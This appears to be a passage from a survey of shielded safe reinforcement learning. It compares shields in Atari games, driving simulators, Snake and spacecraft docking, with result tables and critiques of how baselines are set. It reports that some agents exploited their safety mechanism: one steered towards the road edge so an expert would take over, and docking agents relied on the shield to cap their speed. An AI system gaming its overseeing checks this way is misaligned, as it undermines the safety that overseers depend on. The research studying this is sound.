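
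To improve the critic, ProSh also runs some episodes in which the shielded agent acts normally up to a certain step and the backup policy then takes over. This teaches the critic how much cost the safest policy incurs from many of the states the agent reaches, not only from those near the start.

The researchers tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs per method. They compared it with five other methods for learning under a cost limit. PPO-Saute tracks how much of the limit remains and changes the reward accordingly. CPO and FOCOPS restrict how much the policy can change in one update. The other two methods add adjustable penalties to TD3.

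| Task | Average cost with ProSh | Return with ProSh |
|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running robot) | Within the limit throughout | Above CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Saute |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Within the limit throughout | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, below PPO-Saute |
| Point Circle | Within the limit after an early period | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, above PPO-Saute |
| Car Circle | Within the limit after an early period | Very slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |
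| Point Goal | Mostly within the limit, but not reliably | Below CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car Goal | Within the limit, but not reliably | Slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |

The early violations in the Circle tasks fit the view that a critic is least reliable at the start of training. In the Goal tasks, ProSh was much safer than every other method except PPO-Saute, which was safe but earned almost no reward. Every comparison agent was trained with a safety constraint, so the results cannot show how much the shield reduced return or whether it sped up learning.

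A budget can also make learning harder. Goodall and Belardinelli compared exact RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier method that also has the agent divide up its permitted risk. ProbShield preserves the best return possible under the overall limit, yet it earned less than RECREG on all four tasks. On a grid with coloured goals and bombs, it averaged 19.0 and RECREG averaged 26.3. They attribute the gap to the larger set of choices ProbShield's agent has to learn. A budget may thus avoid the return lost to an overly cautious shield, but leave the agent further below the best return it could learn to achieve. However, ProbShield used PPO and RECREG used Q-learning, which may account for part of the difference.

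### Blocking by people and by emulators in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used a person as the shield. The person watched an agent play an Atari game for about four hours and blocked its catastrophic actions. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking.

The method worked when the catastrophe was easy to recognise. In Pong, the researchers forbade the paddle from moving too close to the bottom of the screen, and the network prevented every violation without affecting what the agent learned. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the network reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The agent found situations in which the network failed, as any reward-seeking policy can when its shield is imperfect. The researchers concluded that the method would need an infeasible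 amount of human labour in more complex environments.

An emulator can replace the person, because a program can save the state of a game, try an action and return to the saved state. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for 30 games and found that the best available agents reliably satisfied very few. Their shield searches a limited number of steps ahead in the emulator and blocks actions that lead to a violation. It made all the agents safer on several properties.

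The shield was added only after these agents had finished training, so the results do not show how shielding during training would affect learning. A short search can also detect a failure too late to prevent it. In Seaquest, for example, the submarine may already be too deep to surface before its oxygen runs out.

### Learned world models in Seaquest

A learned model of the game can replace the emulator. The DreamerV3 algorithm learns such a model from screen images and trains its policy on simulated episodes. Goodall and Belardinelli extended the model to predict violations and used it for shielding in Seaquest. Their shield simulates 512 continuations of the proposed action, each following the backup policy for 30 or 50 steps. If more than 1% of them contain a violation, the backup policy acts instead.

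The shield therefore intervenes only if at least 6 of the 512 continuations contain a violation. Even with a perfect model, chance would cause some errors. The shield would block an action with a true risk of 0.5% about 5% of the time, and allow one with a true risk of 2% about 6% of the time. The shield draws new continuations at each step, so an action blocked by chance at one step may be allowed at the next. Errors in the learned model can keep a route blocked until further training corrects them.

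The researchers trained agents under two separate rules. Under the first, the submarine could surface only with a diver on board and had to avoid running out of oxygen or being hit. Under the second, it had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. They compared RECREG with ordinary DreamerV3, a version of DreamerV3 with an adjustable penalty, and approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), which they published in 2023 and which builds a shield on a learned world model. The table gives averages over five runs, with violations counted per 10,000 steps.

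| Method | Score, first rule | Violations, first rule | Score, second rule | Violations, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no shield | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with penalty | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350 | 4.2 | 2,480 | 2.0 |
| RECREG | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |

The RECREG shield reduced violations of the second rule by 86% and the AMBS shield by 89%, with no sign of a lower score. The penalty reduced violations about as much, but agents trained with it scored less than a quarter as many points as unshielded agents.

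Under the first rule, violations fell by only 16% with RECREG and 21% with AMBS. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that this rule closely matches good play, so the unshielded agent already had a reason to follow it. The game's settings also limited what any shield could do, because each step had a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A last-moment dodge would therefore fail a quarter of the time, even if the shield chose it correctly.

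Under the first rule, RECREG scored 29% (700 points) higher than the unshielded agent, but this difference is uncertain because the standard errors were about 326 and 400 points. The results are better evidence that these shields did not harm the score in Seaquest than that they raised it. In the 2017 experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a shield for oxygen and surfacing also left performance in this game unchanged.

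Runs took between eight hours and a day. Shielding roughly doubled the computing time, so an unshielded agent could have trained for about twice as many steps in the same time.

### When danger costs no reward

The same kind of shield lowered returns substantially in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot used images from a front-facing camera to drive towards a series of goals while avoiding hazards, and earned 1 point for each goal it reached. The violation rate is the share of steps with a violation.

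| Task | Return, no shield | Return, RECREG | Violation rate, no shield | Violation rate, RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, first level | 22.2 | 17.3 | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Point robot, second level | 20.6 | 7.9 | 18.8% | 2.1% |
| Car, first level | 17.4 | 7.6 | 8.4% | 0.4% |

RECREG reduced violations by about 90% or more, but returns fell by 22% to 62%. AMBS gave very similar results. Differences in reward probably explain much of the contrast with Seaquest. A submarine that is hit loses a life and the chance to score more points, so avoiding danger also helps its score. In the robot tasks, driving through a hazard does not reduce the reward and can be the shortest way to the goal, so an unshielded agent has no reason to go around it.

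DreamerV3 with a penalty kept more of the return than RECREG on all three tasks (19.1, 12.7 and 11.2), but its violation rates were between 1.6 and 12 times as high. No agent in these tests had an exact shield, so it is unclear how much of RECREG's lost return was unavoidable because it had to go around the hazards and how much came from false alarms.

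## Driving: collisions avoided and progress lost

Other drivers may brake, speed up or change lanes at any moment. A driving shield has to account for some of these possibilities, and the more it accounts for, the fewer manoeuvres it permits the car.

### What a driving shield checks

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) describes a typical design. The agent chooses between staying in its lane, moving left and moving right. For each choice, a planner generates possible paths of up to 2.7 seconds and adds emergency braking at the end. The shield calculates everywhere the surrounding vehicles could be in that time and masks any manoeuvre with no collision-free path. If every manoeuvre is masked, a cruise control that always keeps a safe distance takes over.

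This kind of forecast is called set-based prediction. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) covers all acceptable behaviour of other road users, including those that might be hidden from view. The predicted region grows quickly. If a car can speed up or brake at 8 metres per second squared, its possible positions span 8 metres after one second and 72 metres after three. In dense traffic, the regions of neighbouring cars soon overlap and leave no free road between them.

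A shield that predicts a narrower range of behaviour from other cars permits more manoeuvres, but it may miss a danger when a driver does something outside that range. For example, *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) predicts other cars' behaviour with a model of how people decide to change lanes.

Some shields adjust the agent's planned path instead of masking manoeuvres. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020) replaces an unsafe plan with the closest safe one, and every plan ends in a braking manoeuvre. RTS considers only stationary obstacles, so it doesn't need to predict what other drivers will do. Wang and Althoff apply a similar correction in traffic, replanning the car's path if it conflicts with the predicted positions of other vehicles.

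*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler check. The agent can speed up, keep its speed, slow down or change lanes. The shield checks whether the agent is a safe distance from four vehicles, the ones ahead and behind in its own lane and in the next lane. If all four distances are safe, the shield permits all four actions. But in 7 of the 16 possible combinations of safe and unsafe distances, it permits only one action.

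### How a cautious prediction closes a gap

Suppose an automated car is about to merge into a 45-metre gap between two cars in the main lane, with all traffic moving at 20 metres per second. The automated car is 5 metres long and would enter 10 metres behind the car ahead, leaving 30 metres to the car behind.

The merge takes 2 seconds. After it, the car behind must be able to stop in time if the automated car brakes hard. The safe distance, in the form that Krasowski, Wang and Althoff use, is

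d = (v_f² − v_l²) / (2b) + v_f t,

where v_f is the speed of the following car, v_l is the speed of the leading car, b is their maximum braking and t is the following driver's reaction time. Here b is 8 metres per second squared and t is half a second.

If the shield assumes that the car behind may accelerate during the merge, that car gets closer and also needs more room to stop.

| Assumed acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after 2 s (m/s) | Distance lost | Safe distance after the merge | Distance needed at the start | Merge allowed? |
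|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 m | 10 m | 10 m | Yes |
| 2 | 24 | 4 m | 23 m | 27 m | Yes |
| 4 | 28 | 8 m | 38 m | 46 m | No |
| 8 | 36 | 16 m | 74 m | 90 m | No |

Raising the assumed acceleration from 2 to 4 rules out the gap, even if the driver behind never accelerates. If every gap in the main lane is 45 metres long, the automated car drives to the end of the ramp and stops. It then needs an even larger gap, because the traffic is now moving 20 metres per second faster than the car.

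A shield can allow more merges by relying on other drivers to obey traffic rules. If it assumes that the car behind will not exceed 22 metres per second, the distance needed in the last row falls from 90 metres to 20. The merge is then safe only as long as that driver obeys the limit.

Delayed information makes a shield more restrictive. With an assumed acceleration of 2 m/s² and data that are half a second old, the shield has to allow for 2.5 seconds of acceleration. The distance needed rises from 27 metres to about 33, so the shield no longer allows the merge. *Towards Responsible AI* presents a shield that handles delayed observations in the CARLA driving simulator. The shield allowed for any braking or acceleration by a car approaching the same intersection, and it prevented every collision.

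The car may lose the merge because of the safety requirement or because the shield is more conservative than the requirement. If the car must be safe whatever the driver behind might physically do, the requirement rules out the merge. If it only has to be safe when that driver obeys the speed limit, a shield that also guards against speeding is too conservative.

### Lane changes on a highway

A shield can reduce a car's progress only slightly on a straight road. Zoon (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained agents in CARLA with double DQN, a version of DQN that overestimates values less. In one scenario the car had to drive straight in an empty lane, and in the other it also had to avoid other vehicles in the lane.

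Zoon tested two shields. One predicted the next state and checked whether it was safe. The other allowed only actions within a certain range of what a simple safe policy would choose. Neither shielded agent had a collision during or after training, and both drove about as efficiently as the unshielded agent or better. The shields did not clearly reduce the car's progress, but these scenarios did not require it to find a gap in another lane.

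Krasowski, Wang and Althoff tested lane changes with 5.1 hours of recorded German highway traffic. They removed one vehicle from each recording, and the agent had to drive from that vehicle's starting position to its final one, usually in about 12.5 seconds. The agents learned with PPO and used either a standard neural network or an LSTM, which has a memory of earlier observations.

The unshielded agents needed three million training steps, while the shielded agents needed one million. The reward curves exaggerate the early difference because the unshielded agents lost reward for driving too close to other vehicles, which the shield prevented. However, the frequency of lane changes settled much faster with the shield.

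The researchers also switched the shield on to test the agents that had trained without it. The table gives the share of test drives in which the agent reached its goal, with the share in which it collided in brackets.

| Network | No shield in training or test | Shield in test only | Shield in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.0% (1.3%) | 87% (0%) | 87.5% (0%) |
| Standard | 97.1% (0.8%) | 87% (0%) | 75.4% (0%) |

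Adding the shield after training reduced progress by 8 to 10 percentage points. Training under the shield caused no further loss for the LSTM, but the standard network lost another 12 points. The standard network trained without the shield reached 87% when run under the same shield, so the additional loss comes from poorer learning. With only one agent of each kind, however, this difference could be due to chance.

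The safe-distance rule and the cautious prediction together account for the first 8 to 10 points. The original human drivers all reached the goal, by definition, but sometimes violated the safe distance to do so. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff report that the shielded agents drove more cautiously than people in dense traffic, where the predicted regions left little free space.

Slow driving probably explains little of the loss, because all the agents and the human drivers had almost the same average speed. Blocked lane changes are a more likely cause. The recordings contain only about one lane change per ten drives, so a loss of 8 to 10 points could mean the shield blocked many of the lane changes the agents needed.

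The shielded agents did worse without the shield, as Huang and Ontañón's harvesting agents did without their mask. Without the shield, the agents using the LSTM collided in 23% of test drives, and those using the standard network collided in 27%.

Checking every manoeuvre slowed training. Each training step took about 49 times as long with the shield as without it (5.46 seconds versus 0.112 seconds). Even though the shielded run had a third as many steps, it took 16 times as long overall.

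### Crossing an intersection

The loss was much larger in Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (2022). They used traffic recorded at two crossroads and a T-junction in Aachen, leaving out pedestrians and cyclists. The agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps and chose among 63 combinations of lane, direction and acceleration, plus a fallback manoeuvre.

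The shield had two parts. The lane check kept a safe distance to vehicles in the same lane and during lane changes. The intersection check kept the car out of any part of the intersection that another vehicle could reach at the same time. The researchers also trained agents with only one of the two checks. The table shows the share of test drives that reached the goal, with collisions in brackets.

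| Shield | First crossroads | Second crossroads | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane check only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Intersection check only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.0%) | 28.8% (0.0%) |

At both crossroads, the lane check raised the share of goals reached by about 10 percentage points and reduced collisions. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff attribute the gain to the agent having fewer and safer actions to choose from, which made learning easier. The intersection check lowered the share of goals reached at all three sites, but only the two checks together prevented all collisions caused by the agent.

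The intersection check ignored right of way. Suppose the agent is waiting to cross, and another car is 30 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second. The car would arrive in 3 seconds at that speed, but could arrive in about 1.8 seconds if it accelerated at 8 metres per second squared, the limit in this study. The agent needs at least 2.2 seconds to cover the 20 metres to the far side from a standstill, so it has to wait, even if the other driver is obliged to yield.

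The researchers attribute the low share of goals reached mainly to these cautious assumptions, and expect that adding traffic rules to the prediction would help. They left out a fourth, more complex junction because the shielded agent could not use the signs and traffic lights and mostly stopped there. The gap between shielded and unshielded agents stayed at roughly 20 to 40 points throughout training, which suggests that more training would not have closed it. The researchers did not test the unshielded agents with the shield on, so exactly how much of the gap is due to learning is unknown.

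### Training with an expert who takes over

A shield can also rely on a skilled driver instead of a prediction. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) used a trained expert policy as the shield. If the expert would be very unlikely to choose the agent's proposed action, the expert takes over. The agent learns from both the expert's actions and its own, using a version of SAC.

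The agents trained in the MetaDrive simulator on 100 road layouts with traffic, cones and warning triangles. Each run lasted about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, and the researchers repeated it five times. They tested the agents on 50 new layouts with the expert switched off. The cost below is the average number of collisions per drive.

| Method | Goals reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert takeover | 85% | 0.56 |
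| SAC with a fixed penalty for collisions | 68% | 8.68 |
| SAC with an adjustable penalty | 65% | 2.21 |
| Copying recorded expert driving | 57% | 0.13 |
| The expert itself | 86% | 1.26 |

The agent came within a percentage point of its expert's success rate, so unfinished learning or a cautious shield can account for only a small loss relative to the expert. It averaged 27.5 km/h. The agent that only copied recorded driving had fewer collisions, but it averaged 15.1 km/h and reached fewer goals. No shield was active for that second agent, so its caution came from the learned policy.

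Peng and colleagues also gave the agent an adjustable penalty for causing interventions, so that it would learn to drive without help. An agent trained without this penalty learned to steer straight towards the edge of the road, because the expert always took over and earned the reward. This agent never reached its goal when it drove without the expert.

Performance also depended on the rule for when the expert took over. The success rate fell to 57% when the expert intervened only if the car was too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. Peng and colleagues explain that simple distance rules miss many dangerous situations. A stricter version of the original rule also worsened performance, because it left the agent less freedom to explore.

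The faster learning comes partly from the expert's demonstrations of good driving, not from safety alone. The step count excludes the expert's training, which used batches of 160,000 steps, each almost as long as the agent's entire run. Using a human expert removes the need for this training. In a small trial on one map, with a person ready to take over, the agent reached a 90% success rate in 15,000 steps, while SAC with the adjustable penalty needed 185,000 for a similar result.

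### Merging and exiting in 2026

Yan and colleagues compared several kinds of shield on the same tasks in CARLA. One baseline uses the method from *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, 2018), which tries the agent's actions in order of estimated value and executes the first safe one. A second version also converts merging and exiting into the simpler problem of driving on two lanes.

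Yan and colleagues' own method uses up to 11 DQNs. The first chooses from all four actions. If the shield rejects its choice, a second network trained without that action proposes another, and so on until the shield accepts one. They also divide the reward into stages, so the agent earns some of it for moving into the correct lane before it reaches the exit.

Each agent trained for 500,000 steps in medium traffic. The researchers then tested it in ten sets of 100 drives.

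| Method | Merging: no collision | Merging: succeeded | Exiting: no collision | Exiting: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no shield | 97.3% | 59.3% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| DQN with an adjustable penalty | 57.1% | 57.1% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Takeover by a rule-based driver | 48.2% | 89.3% | 97.8% | 0.1% |
| Highest-valued safe action | 100% | 87.0% | 99.7% | 42.3% |
| Same, with two-lane translation | 100% | 86.2% | 99.4% | 50.2% |
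| Yan and colleagues' method | 100% | 89.8% | 100% | 80.2% |

The shield did not prevent the agents from learning to exit. The agent that took the highest-valued safe action succeeded in 42.3% of drives, while the unshielded agent never did. The last two methods in the table use the same translation and check similar safe distances, but their success rates differ by 30 percentage points, so most of that difference probably comes from learning. The comparison does not isolate how much of the remaining 20% is due to the safety rules.

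On merging, the rule-based takeover succeeded in 89.3% of drives but avoided collisions in only 48.2%. At least 41.1% of drives must therefore count as both a success and a collision, so a high success rate does not necessarily mean the driving was safe.

The speeds in this study were also low for a highway. Other traffic started at 5 to 6 metres per second, and the agents could not exceed 10. With the study's maximum braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but 75 metres from 30. The required gaps would be much longer at normal highway speeds, so the shield could block many more merges. The simulator also gave the agents the exact positions of other vehicles, without sensor errors.

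Exiting also shows why the intervention rate is a poor measure of lost progress. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) treats a high rate as a sign that the shield and the agent are poorly matched. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and limits the lost return to

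ηΔ / (1 − γ),

where η is the highest probability of an intervention at any step and Δ is the largest reward that one intervention can cost. With η at 1%, Δ at 1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 1.

But the proof includes only the immediate loss at each intervention, as if the shielded and unshielded cars faced the same situations afterward. If the shield blocks a lane change just before an exit, the car misses the exit and loses all the reward beyond it. A single intervention in a 320-step drive, a rate of only 0.3%, can therefore decide whether the drive succeeds.

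### Collisions caused by other drivers

The two studies with recorded traffic report 0% collision rates, but both exclude collisions in which a recorded car hits the agent from behind, because the agent did not cause them. Recorded cars repeat their original movements and cannot react to the agent, so the car behind may hit it if it slows down where the original driver did not.

This is reasonable for judging whether the shield meets its own guarantee, but it leaves out a possible side effect. A cautious car may brake or stop more often, which could lead to more rear-end collisions on a real road. Testing this would require simulated drivers who react realistically to the agent.

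Yan and colleagues count all collisions, including those in tests where nearby cars deliberately cut in. On two lanes, their agent avoided collisions in 92.9% of these drives, compared with 38.0% for the agent that took the highest-valued safe action and 5.0% for the unshielded one. On three lanes, their agent had no collisions in normal traffic but collided in 13.4% of drives when other cars cut in. Its average speed fell only from 7.3 to 6.7 metres per second. The study does not separate collisions by cause, so some may have been unavoidable.

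A car that cuts in can leave the agent too close to the cars ahead and behind at once. If the next lane is also unsafe, Yan and colleagues' shield only lets the agent keep its speed, which does not guarantee safety. To rule out these collisions, the shield would have to keep enough distance for any neighbouring car to cut in at any time. In dense traffic, that would keep the agent out of many of the gaps it needs.

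An agent can also avoid collisions by pulling out and forcing other drivers to brake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) addresses this at intersections by training an agent to minimise the braking it causes in other traffic, while predictions of other vehicles' movements keep its exploration safe. If this braking isn't measured, an aggressive agent could appear to make better progress than a considerate one with the same collision rate.

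## How baselines and test conditions change the measured effect

A study that compares shielded and unshielded training also has to choose whether the shield stays on in the final test. Let R(train, test) be the average return, with "on" or "off" in each place. A common comparison tests each agent under the conditions it trained in. The difference then combines two effects:

R(on, on) − R(off, off) = [R(on, on) − R(off, on)] + [R(off, on) − R(off, off)].

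The left bracket is the effect of training with the shield when the agent is also tested with it, and the right bracket is the effect of turning the shield on at test time for an agent trained without it. To separate the two effects, a study must measure at least three of the four combinations of training and testing with or without the shield.

### Two-player Snake

In 2022, Könighofer and colleagues tested online shielding in a game where two snakes compete in a maze. The agent wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its opponent. The shield estimates the risk of a collision in the next few moves. In one experiment, the reward encouraged DQN agents to cut off the other snake, which requires taking risks. The agents trained for 270,000 steps, and each final policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict shield that limited the risk to 1%.

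| Training | Reward, shield off | Wins, shield off | Reward, shield on | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.13 | 870 | 95.97 | 913 |
| 1% risk limit | 39.06 | 698 | 93.26 | 906 |
| 1% risk limit, blocked actions penalised | 60.28 | 776 | 97.50 | 919 |
| 50% risk limit, blocked actions penalised | 45.05 | 741 | 96.89 | 925 |

All the shielded agents earned more than the unshielded one during training. In the test, switching the shield on added 17.8 points to the unshielded agent's reward, and training with the shield at the 1% limit subtracted 2.7. Testing each agent only under its training conditions would have combined these effects, making shielded training seem to add 15.1 points (93.26 against 78.13).

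The four agents' results were too close to rank when they were tested with the shield on, because chance could produce a difference of about 25 wins in 1,000 games. The agent trained without a shield was clearly ahead when the shield was off. But the table has only one result for each kind of training, so it does not show how much results vary between training runs.

An earlier experiment with a simpler Q-learning agent is harder to interpret. The agent trained with a shield won 96 of 100 test games and the agent trained without one won 54, but the description does not make clear whether the second agent also had the shield during these games. If it did not, some of the 42 extra wins came from the first agent's use of the shield during the test.

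### Telling the agent which actions are unsafe

The last two agents in the Snake table trained with what Könighofer and colleagues call an informed shield. It gives the agent a reward of −100 for every action it blocks, including actions the agent did not propose. An ordinary shield does not give these penalties.

With the 1% limit, this information raised the number of shield-off wins from 698 to 776, closing about 45% of the gap to the agent trained without a shield. The researchers suggest that the agent still had trouble learning the rule because the penalty applies to actions that might cause a collision several moves later, rather than to the move that causes it.

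The size of the penalty may also mislead the agent. An action with a 2% risk of a 100-point loss has an expected loss of 2 points, but the informed shield subtracts 100, as it would if the agent were certain to die.

Another agent earned no reward for cutting off its opponent and mostly collected apples. The informed shield with the 1% limit clearly reduced its collisions in tests with the shield off, but the one with the 50% limit did not. Training without a shield still produced the safest policy.

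### An experiment with 880 agents

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, examined whether such results depend on the shield, the algorithm or the reward. An ablation study changes or removes one component at a time. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations. A seed is a number that determines an agent's initial network and random choices. They then tested each trained agent 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off.

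In the simplest task, the agent had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. In the other two, a spacecraft had to dock with another in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started at rest, 100 to 150 metres away, and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The shield enforced a speed limit of about 0.2 + 0.002d metres per second, where d is the distance between the two spacecraft in metres.

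The study compared five ways of training with PPO and SAC:

1. No shield and no penalty.
2. No shield, but a penalty for violations.
3. A shield and no penalty.
4. A shield and a penalty for interventions.
5. A shield, with the algorithm storing the executed action instead of the proposed one.

The docking tasks used four shields. A switching shield hands control to a fallback policy at the last moment, while a correcting shield uses projection to meet a control barrier condition. Each kind had a "fixed" version, with a safe set that the designers wrote down in advance, and a "simulated" version, which simulates the fallback policy to find out which states are safe. The pendulum task had only a simulated switching shield and no agents with a violation penalty.

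The table shows how often PPO agents docked, with the shield on and then off.

| Task | Shield | Violation penalty, no shield in training | Shield, no penalty | Shield and intervention penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Switching, fixed | 67% / 68% | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% |
| 2D | Switching, simulated | 91% / 93% | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% |
| 2D | Correcting, fixed | 68% / 69% | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% |
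| 2D | Correcting, simulated | 78% / 76% | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% |
| 3D | Switching, fixed | 90% / 89% | 60% / 55% | 94% / 93% |
| 3D | Switching, simulated | 81% / 79% | 50% / 44% | 89% / 92% |
| 3D | Correcting, fixed | 88% / 89% | 68% / 54% | 89% / 89% |
| 3D | Correcting, simulated | 3% / 80% | 3% / 0% | 3% / 0% |

Hamilton and colleagues ranked the training methods by how agents performed with the shield off. Agents trained without a shield but penalized for violations were consistently among the best. They docked in at least 68% of these tests in every row of the results table, while agents trained with a shield and penalized when it intervened docked in 0% to 93%, depending on the row. The researchers recommend training with a shield and an intervention penalty if the agent must stay safe while it trains.

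With the simulated switching shield, the intervention penalty raised shield-on success from 50% to 89% in three dimensions but lowered it from 92% to 73% in two dimensions.

Some agents came to depend on the shield, apparently because they had learned to keep accelerating and let it limit their speed. Under the fixed correcting shield in two dimensions, agents without a penalty took 327 steps per flight, close to the roughly 310 steps that a flight from 125 m takes at the speed limit. The shield intervened on 288 of the 327 steps. With the shield off, these agents' flights lasted only 137 steps, and 77% failed.

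The kind of shield also affected how fast agents learned. Among PPO agents trained with an intervention penalty and tested without the shield, those that had used switching shields generally needed fewer steps to reach a high return. Agents that had used correcting shields achieved their first successful dockings sooner, but their return then took longer to rise. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because a switching shield doesn't intervene until the last moment, which lets the agent collect more varied data. The fixed switching shield gave the most consistent results.

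Training on the executed action, meaning the action after any correction by the shield, severely hurt PPO's results. PPO agents trained this way docked in at most 3% of tests. On the pendulum, they scored 851 out of 1,000 when tested with the shield and 307 without it, while SAC agents trained the same way scored about 985 in both tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that a shielded agent's critic should learn from the executed action, which may suit SAC but is evidently risky for PPO.

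Hamilton and colleagues conclude that on-policy algorithms benefit more from shields than off-policy ones. The docking tasks are weak evidence for this, because the off-policy SAC agents docked in no more than 6% of two-dimensional tests under any training method. The researchers note that the reward function had been designed for PPO, an on-policy algorithm.

### Why the rankings disagree

In two-dimensional docking with the fixed correcting shield, the shielded agents without a penalty did better than the penalised unshielded agents in shield-on tests (96% against 68%) but worse in shield-off tests (23% against 69%). A designer who will always keep this shield should therefore prefer the shielded agents, while one who might remove it should prefer the unshielded agents.

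In the obstacle-avoidance tests of *CBF-RL*, agents trained with only a filter reached the goal in 98.8% of tests with the filter on, but in only 38.7% without it, compared with 51.4% for agents trained with neither a filter nor a safety reward. Agents trained with both reached the goal in 99.0% of tests with the filter and 92.7% without it.

In shield-off tests, however, agents trained with the safety reward alone reached 91.9%, so adding the filter during training made almost no difference to the final policy. The filter mattered more when the researchers added random disturbances to the dynamics, where agents trained with both the reward and the filter reached 91.7%, compared with 87.6% for the reward alone. The paper has no shield-on results for agents trained without the filter, so its results don't measure how much filtered training improves performance when the filter stays on.

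Gradually switching the shield off during training can prepare an agent to be tested without it, as in Carr and colleagues' grid worlds. Without such preparation, performance can drop severely when the shield is removed, as it did for the figure-eight drone that trained with a weak correction penalty. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that performance can also drop when a designer adds a shield only after training.

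A test with the shield on can also measure almost nothing about the agent. In the last row of the docking table, the shield intervened on practically every step. All three groups of agents trained with a shield had the same average return, −10.48, because the shield was controlling the craft. The penalised agents trained without a shield docked in 80% of tests on their own and in 3% with this shield.

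*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports a milder case, in which policies that trained or ran under an overly conservative shield did only slightly better than random actions under the same shield. Researchers can detect this problem by testing a random policy with the shield on. If the random policy scores about as well as the trained agents, the results cannot be used to rank those agents.

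The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. The shielded docking agents with a 96% success rate had an average return of −18.8, while the penalised agents with a 68% success rate had an average return of 1.7. The return in these tests included safety penalties for every agent. Each intervention reduced the return by only 0.001, so most of the reduction must have come from the penalty of at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. The shield apparently let the craft exceed the limit slightly for much of the flight.

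### How an unfair baseline creates a gain

Hamilton and colleagues began their study after trying to reproduce published gains with the original code. They found that many comparisons favoured the safe method, and that almost all the gains disappeared when the conditions were made equal. They do not name the studies, so this claim is hard to check, but every fault they describe could produce a false gain.

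A shielded agent can appear to perform better than an unshielded one because it starts in safer states. Suppose two agents drive equally well and succeed in 90% of drives that start safely. If a fifth of the unshielded agent's drives start too close to a wall to stop, its overall success rate is 72%. Removing those starts only for the shielded agent makes it look 18 points better. The main comparison in *Safety Filtering While Training* had this imbalance during training, but not in its tests.

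Some simulators continue after a crash, so the unshielded agent has to learn how to drive out of a wall. If it crashes at step 50 of a 200-step episode, three quarters of that episode's data come from after the crash. A shielded agent that avoids the crash collects four times as much useful driving data in the same number of steps. Hamilton and colleagues therefore end the episode after any failure that a real machine could not recover from.

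Ending episodes at failure can encourage an agent to fail if rewards are negative. For example, an agent that loses half a point per step loses 100 points by balancing a pendulum for 200 steps, but only 5 by letting it fall after 10. To prevent this, the researchers added 5 points to the pendulum's reward at every step.

Researchers may tune their own method but leave the baseline at its default settings, which can change how the methods rank. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe-learning methods, none of them a shield, on simulated robot tasks. In a task where a robot pushes a block, three methods initially scored between 25 and 34. Reducing one PPO setting, which limits how far an update can change the policy, raised all three to about 81 and moved them ahead of FOCOPS, which had been outscoring them.

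**Too few training runs can make a comparison misleading.** If a method and its baseline each succeed in half their runs, the best of ten runs of the method will almost certainly look successful, while a single run of the baseline has a 50% chance. Averages over a few runs can also mislead. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first few happened to agree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an Atari benchmark on which comparing averages over five runs would make a useless change look beneficial about half the time.

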